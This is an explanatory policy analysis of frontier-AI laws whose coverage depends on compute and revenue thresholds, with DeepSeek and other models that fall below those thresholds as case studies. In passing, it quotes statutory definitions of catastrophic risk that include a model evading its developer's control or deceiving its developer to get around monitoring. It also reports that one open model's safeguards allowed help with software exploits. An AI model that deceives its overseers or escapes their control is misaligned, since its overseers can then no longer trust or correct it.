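# AI laws that bind only the largest developers, and the models and actors they leave out

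## How the laws decide which developers they cover

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws meant to prevent catastrophes that the most capable AI systems could cause or help people to cause, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a power grid. The laws impose duties on some developers, the companies that train AI models (the programs underneath products such as ChatGPT). Whether a developer is covered depends mainly on how much computing power went into training its model. In the three American states, the heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the year before.

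These tests leave out many models and actors, some of which may be dangerous. A coverage gap is a model or actor that could contribute to catastrophic harm but that a law's tests exclude from its duties. California's legislators knew they were accepting such gaps. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive copy of the enacted law, opens with findings on the need to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The findings also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

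None of the three states requires government approval before a company releases a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the California law into practice, calls the approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. It lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices that will shape California's policy for years.

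### Training compute, FLOP and open weights

The three states and the EU each set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, describes training compute as the total computational effort of the training process. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text or other data, until the model predicts that data well. The adjustments consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and each one performed on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as much.

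There are two common ways to work the number out. One starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 chip manages in a large training run. A developer with 30,000 of these chips then reaches 10^26 operations in a little over three months, and 10^25 in about ten days. The other way starts from the model and its data:

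compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate in the list of largest known models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI development. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the European threshold and below the American one.

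Llama is also an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the trained weights instead of keeping them on its own servers and selling access, so anyone can download the model, run it and modify it, including by training out its safeguards. The state laws have no exemption for open weights. They define "deploying" a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. The EU's AI Act is more lenient and exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless they count as among the most capable.

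### The tests in order

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word, so the same three questions apply under all three laws. Is the model a foundation model? Did its training use more than 10^26 operations? Did the developer, together with its affiliates, have gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year?

To count as a foundation model under these laws, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chatbot model easily meets all three conditions, but a weather-forecasting system doesn't, so the laws don't cover it regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

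A foundation model above the compute threshold is a frontier model. The count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. None of the three definitions mentions the computing power used to generate training data with a stronger model. This omission matters for distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

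A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In New York, companies that only use, license or host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the amended act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. This leaves out deployers, the people and companies that use AI systems.

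Under the last test, a frontier developer with more than 500 million dollars in revenue is a large frontier developer. The statutes refer to gross revenue, so income from oil or advertising counts as much as income from AI. Affiliates' revenue also counts, and affiliates include any company under common control, so a start-up with no sales can qualify through its owner. When the start-up xAI released its Grok-3 model in February 2025, Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, so a rule like this one would have counted X's revenue as xAI's.

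Three models from Epoch AI's list show how the questions work together. Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B isn't, so Meta's vast revenue makes no difference, because the revenue question applies only to developers with a frontier model. Likewise, Saudi Aramco is one of the richest companies in the world, but it has no obligations under the three states' laws for its Metabrain model, which was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

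None of the questions concerns danger. The statutes do define catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must follow one of three routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
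- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a covered developer has to assess and report, but not which developers are covered. It includes only risks that arise from a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model. Strictly, a smaller developer's model that could walk somebody through making a nerve agent poses no "catastrophic risk" under these sections. California's whistleblower chapter is slightly wider because its definition refers to foundation models in general, so staff at a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller models.

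The laws exclude very few developers by location. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, amended 2026) applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), all three laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a business or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer under either state's law.

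Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as having systemic risk based on their capabilities, not their developers' revenue. The category depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and that the European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

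| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
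| Which models | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 |
| Who is bound | Whoever trained the model or began to | Same | Same | The provider that puts the model on the EU market |
| Line for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same | Systemic-risk status of the model |
| Duties below that line | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements on catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements on catastrophic risk | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection | Technical documentation; information for companies building on the model; copyright policy; summary of training data |
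| Added duties above it | Published safety framework; risk assessments in the transparency report; regular summaries on internal use; anonymous reporting channel for staff | Framework; risk assessments; summaries on internal use; registration and a share of running costs | Framework; risk assessments; summaries on internal use; registration and fee; anonymous reporting channel; yearly independent audit | Notice to the Commission; model evaluation; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity |
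| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Same as New York, in the bill's engrossed text | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York dates come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Illinois ones from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), both law-firm alerts.

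### What a smaller frontier developer still owes

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has fewer duties, but a company with 40 million dollars in sales that trains a frontier model on investors' money must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version of it. The report must give basic information, none of it about the model's dangers: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

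The duty to report incidents has more substance, and it applies to every frontier developer. The statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

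Only the deception clause can apply before anybody is hurt. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California and Illinois also encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold. The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same words as California's law for this voluntary reporting.

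The duties that deal directly with risk start above 500 million dollars. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In it the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Its transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and their results. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. This matters because a transparency report is due only when a model is released, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial stake in the developer.

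The threshold affects enforcement even more than the list of duties. The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers, as does the one in Illinois's engrossed bill, the version that preceded final passage. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law but owe no fine under it. The main exception is California's whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee sue a frontier developer of any size, obtain an order against retaliation and recover legal fees.

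The laws therefore leave three groups: developers with full duties and fines, frontier developers with light duties and almost no fines, and everyone else, with neither. The importance of the middle group depends on how many companies are in it, and there can't have been many so far. Training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Anthropic, and took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per operation, reaching 10^26 would cost around 100 million dollars. Most companies that can pay that have large revenue or a rich parent. The exceptions are start-ups with a lot of investment and little to sell, which a test based on spending would catch but a test based on revenue misses.

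### Why legislators chose compute

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions need updating, and to favour criteria that a developer can apply before it starts training or releases a model, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead and knows roughly how many operations it will perform, so no one has to agree on what "dangerous" means or wait for a finished model to test. A small firm can see that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer.

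Developers can easily measure training compute from their own logs, but outsiders have to trust the developer's figure or estimate it themselves. Many developers publish neither parameter counts nor chip numbers, and in those cases Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The legal threshold falls in the middle of that range.

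Lawmakers also chose compute because it correlates with capability. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI's method works. But this relationship changes as training methods improve. In the same check, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 operations, more than four times the 1.0 × 10^24 it actually used. Because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, a threshold that once separated the strongest models from the rest gradually stops doing so.

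People who favour compute thresholds mostly accept their limits. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it to detect models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations of the model itself to decide which precautions are appropriate. In its comments to California's working group on frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI similarly calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. The European rule comes fairly close to this advice, because the developer can argue a model out of the category and the Commission can bring one in. The state laws don't follow it, because their duties apply to models above 10^26 operations even if they prove harmless, and officials have no occasion to examine models below that threshold.

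The case for exempting small developers rests partly on cost, and doesn't depend on their models being safe. Writing a safety framework, keeping it current, paying an auditor and filing quarterly summaries take a handful of staff, which is a negligible expense for Google but may be a tenth of the payroll at a start-up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk, and turns rules meant for exceptional cases into general ones. Exemptions also limit how much regulators have to review, since an office that can read ten frameworks closely probably can't do the same with two hundred. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly describes California's thresholds as an attempt to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks without burdening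 smaller companies and less capable systems.

Whether the exemption for smaller developers is worthwhile depends on how many of the models that could contribute to a catastrophe come from outside the largest training runs and the richest companies. If almost none do, the exemption reduces safety very little. If capable models keep getting cheaper to make, or keep spreading from large developers to small ones, it reduces safety more every year. The Center for Data Innovation also worries about this second possibility, noting that distillation and similar techniques produce smaller models that retain much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

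### Where 10^26 and 500 million dollars came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies it as the first compute threshold in force anywhere. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so the threshold covered only future models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The American threshold was almost five times that figure, and the European one, adopted in June 2024, was about half of it. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure.

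President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but by then its compute threshold was already in state legislation. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a California bill with a compute threshold. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), Newsom asked for an approach based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and a working group of experts reported back. Wiener's next bill was SB 53.

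SB 53 was originally broader, but its sponsors narrowed it to meet opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the independent audits planned from 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature instead. The $500 million threshold was therefore negotiated, and nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of which companies' models are dangerous.

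As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, regardless of revenue, and it also covered distilled models. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's definitions and much lower fines. Illinois then adopted the same threshold, and a draft federal bill uses it too. The threshold was chosen in 2023, before anyone had built a model that reached it.

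### How many models and companies are above the lines

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models above a given threshold are estimates, and they quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the French company Mistral and China's ByteDance and Huawei. Another 22 models were too close to the threshold, or too poorly documented, to rule out. Only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, but several of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. In 2026, Crowell & Moring still described "only a handful" of models as above 10^26.

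The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 such models at the start of 2027 and over 200 at the start of 2030. The projections are 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and 80 and 528 if it booms. The paper extrapolates the size of the largest training run, which had been growing about 4.6-fold a year, and the number of notable models released each year. It assumes that the training compute of the other models, relative to the largest run, will be distributed much as it has been since 2010.

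These projections are probably too low, because they include only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, and they count a base model and everything later trained from it as one. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as a single entry. The state laws, by contrast, require a new transparency report for each substantially modified version.

If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level, the largest run of early 2027 will use nearly 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as a run at the 10^26 threshold. Better chips will also make a 10^26 run cheaper, so more small companies will be able to afford one and will become frontier developers without being large ones. The revenue threshold, rather than the compute threshold, will then mostly determine who has to manage catastrophic risk and who only has to publish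 a contact address and report accidents.

California's yearly review is the obvious place to deal with this, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. But the statute requires the department to advise on keeping "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier of development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. Followed literally, this would mean raising the compute threshold as the largest models grow, so the law would no longer cover the smaller developers it had begun to reach.

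## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: capable models trained below the compute thresholds

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chatbot model. On the company's own benchmarks it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models on sale. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It trained both with far less compute than any of the laws' thresholds. Both are weak by the standards of late 2026, but DeepSeek published enough detail for an outsider to check the compute calculations, which few developers do.

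### Counting V3's operations

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens needs one adjustment here. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain 256 small blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them and one block that all tokens share. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those 37 billion cost any arithmetic. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

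6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A conventional model with as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3, using all of them on every token, would have needed about 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, six times the European threshold.

The hardware gives a second estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which comes to about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. A commenter in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, put the chip's peak speed at 1.4 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used, and assumed that the chips averaged 40% of that peak:

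(1.0 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10^24 operations

The 40% is a guess. Ceramic, a company that sells training software, puts V3's utilisation at 23%, and Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, puts it at about 37%. Neither figure is an independent check, because both come from dividing the model's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have performed. At peak speed throughout those hours, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so V3 could have passed the European threshold only by sustaining 71% of peak, and it could not have come near 10^26.

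Anyone can download the weights and count the parameters, but the token count and chip-hours come only from DeepSeek. Those figures are consistent with each other. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives the 2.664 million hours it reports for the main training run. Its 2,048 chips would have needed 54 days for that, which fits its statement that the run took less than two months. DeepSeek would have had to understate the token count threefold to hide a run above the European threshold, and thirtyfold to hide one above the American threshold.

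The widely cited cost of $5.6 million is the same number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. The legal compute count also excludes them, because it doesn't cover experiments on other models.

R1 required little computation beyond V3's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a forerunner called R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and that preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. Together that is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 took. Even if the chips had run at peak speed, they would have performed fewer than 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates a total of 4.0 × 10^24 operations for the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

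Both are foundation models, but they were trained with roughly a thirtieth to a twentieth of the compute that the states' threshold requires, so the developer's revenue doesn't matter. Under the three state laws, DeepSeek would have no obligation to produce transparency reports, incident reports or a framework for models like these. Their training compute was also only a third to a half of the EU's threshold. A company that put such a model on the European market today would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data, but it would have no duty to test for dangerous abilities.

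### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

Developers get more from each operation partly through sparse architectures like V3's, which leave most parameters unused on each token, and partly through better data. They also keep finding better training methods, such as the reinforcement learning that made V3 a much stronger reasoner with 5% more chip time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast all this adds up. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then fitted a simple relationship:

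capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains per unit of ln(compute) with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes within each generation using the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the strongest models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln(compute) lower by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which is about one-sixth of the compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

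Ho and colleagues give a wide range, 1 to 50, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The first Llama generation implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold one and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It also finds much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to any particular year, though algorithms are clearly improving.

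Efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year weaken a fixed threshold as much as raising it by the same factor each year would. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. At a twofold yearly gain, a developer in October 2026 could match the ability of a 10^26 run from 2023 with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At a sixfold gain, it would need about 5 × 10^23, less than a sixth of what V3 used.

DeepSeek's later models fit the faster end of that range. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a September model with 16 billion active parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens using about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the compute used for V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. DeepSeek reports that the newer base model is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding and scores 5 to 10% better on held-out tests. It credits part of the improvement to better training data. If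 the developer's tests of its own models are right, the compute needed for a given ability halved in about five months.

### The models of 2026

Epoch AI also rates models on a combined capability index, built with the same method as Ho and colleagues' scale. The table lists some of those ratings beside the compute estimates.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Capability index | Thresholds passed |
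|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | EU |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 142 | EU |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 | EU and states |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | 145 | EU |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | None |
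| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 | None |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 | Unknown |

The updated R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same, with nearly 90 times less compute on these estimates. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap comes from good methods at Moonshot and how much from wasteful ones at xAI. Because the state laws use a compute threshold, Grok 4 is a frontier model under them and Kimi K2.5 isn't.

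Some American models also fall below the thresholds. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, so it doesn't legally count as a frontier model either.

V4-Pro may exceed the European threshold, but DeepSeek hasn't published the compute for all of its training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. That covers only pre-training, the initial run over a large body of text. DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and merged them into one. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which guides its interpretation, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total. If those later stages took 5% as much compute as pre-training,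 as they did for R1, V4-Pro is above 10^25 and presumed to be a systemic-risk model.

Estimates based on parameters and tokens now miss more of a model's total compute than they used to. When the EU was drafting its act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reasoning training and synthetic data. For closed models, outsiders often don't know even the parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives no compute estimate for most of that year's releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Its only estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 are for older models, and even these can be imprecise. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute from Anthropic's remark about cost, and the resulting range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, covers almost the entire gap between the European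 and American thresholds.

### How far the cheaper models trail

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. This is the nearest substitute for the lag of models below the thresholds, which nobody publishes, because most open-weight models with a compute estimate were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

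Estimates for a single model vary more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal analysis that uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put V4-Pro 2.2 months behind. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it at eight. CAISI attributes much of the spread to the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looks about as capable as American models that were then two months old. On CAISI's own set, which it fixed in advance and which includes non-public tests, V4-Pro performs like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Developers can't tune a model to tests they have never seen, so eight months is probably the better figure.

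Hacking ability matters more here than a general average because the statutes list cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. In 70 tests of narrow hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. It is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

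Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, further narrowed the gap with frontier models in general capability. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, judged that open models were the closest they had been to the frontier since R1. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tests. The amount of compute Moonshot used to train K3 is unknown, so it may exceed the thresholds.

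### Whether a lag of months makes the gap harmless

These lags are the basis of an argument that the coverage gap does little harm. The developers with the largest training runs reach new abilities first, because they have the most compute and everyone has access to roughly similar methods. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in a model that the laws cover, at a company that has to look for it and tell the state. Defenders can then prepare before cheaper models catch up. Software companies can find and fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit, and laboratories that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers. By the time an uncovered developer reaches the same ability, the ability can do less damage.

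In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that a threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve to keep matching the same level of model capability. But they consider this pace an upper limit on how fast it needs to fall, because society may also get better at coping with attacks. If so, regulators might leave the threshold where it is, or even raise it.

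Open models are behind in every measurement, which supports the first step of the argument. The assumption that the lag is long enough to use is weaker. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and at the lags above, two or more generations of open models can catch up with the frontier in that time. A six-month lead helps a good deal against hackers, because fixing a known software flaw takes days or weeks, but stockpiling a vaccine or setting up a screening system can take years.

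The lag also varies by field. V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of the tasks on CAISI's hardest hacking benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5. On a benchmark of expert-level scientific reasoning, the scores were 74% and 79%. Neither test measures the ability to make a weapon, but the lead of covered models looks largest in hacking, where a few months are most useful to defenders, and small in science, where they would need longer. DeepSeek admits that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on long scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which is some evidence against this pattern.

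Another objection is that these laws place no duties on the cheaper model's developer when the model arrives. The developer needn't test it for the ability that the covered companies warned about, or say what safeguards it has. Those safeguards may be weak, and users can remove them from an open-weight model. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

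Public institutes fill part of this gap. CAISI tested V4-Pro in the month of its release, and the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. No law required the developers to cooperate or the institutes to run the tests. The institutes are likely to test prominent models but may miss one from an unknown start-up, and they cannot make a developer act on what they find.

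The argument works best as a reason not to treat every model below the thresholds as an emergency. It doesn't rule out the need for rules, since a duty to test and report would make the interval more useful without stopping anyone from releasing a model.

### A first filter or a poor proxy

The dispute over whether compute should play this role goes back to mid-2024, when machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this passage and her judgment that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that developers can make a model more capable after training, by letting it use more computing power on each answer or by giving it search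 tools, without adding to its training compute.

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts ability, which predicts risk. Each prediction is rough, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" and cite Hooker. They accept it anyway because they want it only as a first filter. Benchmark scores and risk estimates track danger better, but they come later and cost more. Heim and Koessler complained that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about this limited role.

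They also made two predictions that DeepSeek's models soon tested: that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually, and that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Their paper sorted models into tiers and placed those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 operations below the frontier, where regulation would be "a very cautious approach". Within months, DeepSeek released V3, which fell in that tier and competed with the best models on sale. R1 followed with a large gain in reasoning for 5% more chip time. Ho and colleagues find that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024, and that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

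Compute still matters, however. Within each Llama generation, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the measured lags all run in the direction that Heim and Koessler would expect. Their filter finds the strongest models but is bad at clearing the rest, which is what the state laws rely on it to do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes the same middle position, describing thresholds as simple and clean but imprecise. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic, because using a lot of compute when a model runs could raise it from below a threshold to the level of models above it.

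Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the compute threshold should be adjusted over time. He also said that large numbers of models were probably above the existing threshold, which makes it hard to decide whether to raise or lower it.

A state compute threshold of 10^24 would have covered V3, R1 and every successor discussed here, but it would also cover a great many harmless models. Even at 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Unless the revenue threshold also changed, many of the newly covered developers would owe only the light duties.

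A threshold that moves with the frontier, an option Heim and Koessler mention, would keep the list of covered models short and permanently exclude capable models trained with less compute. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, and that run is Grok 4's, it would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, above every DeepSeek model whose training compute can be estimated.

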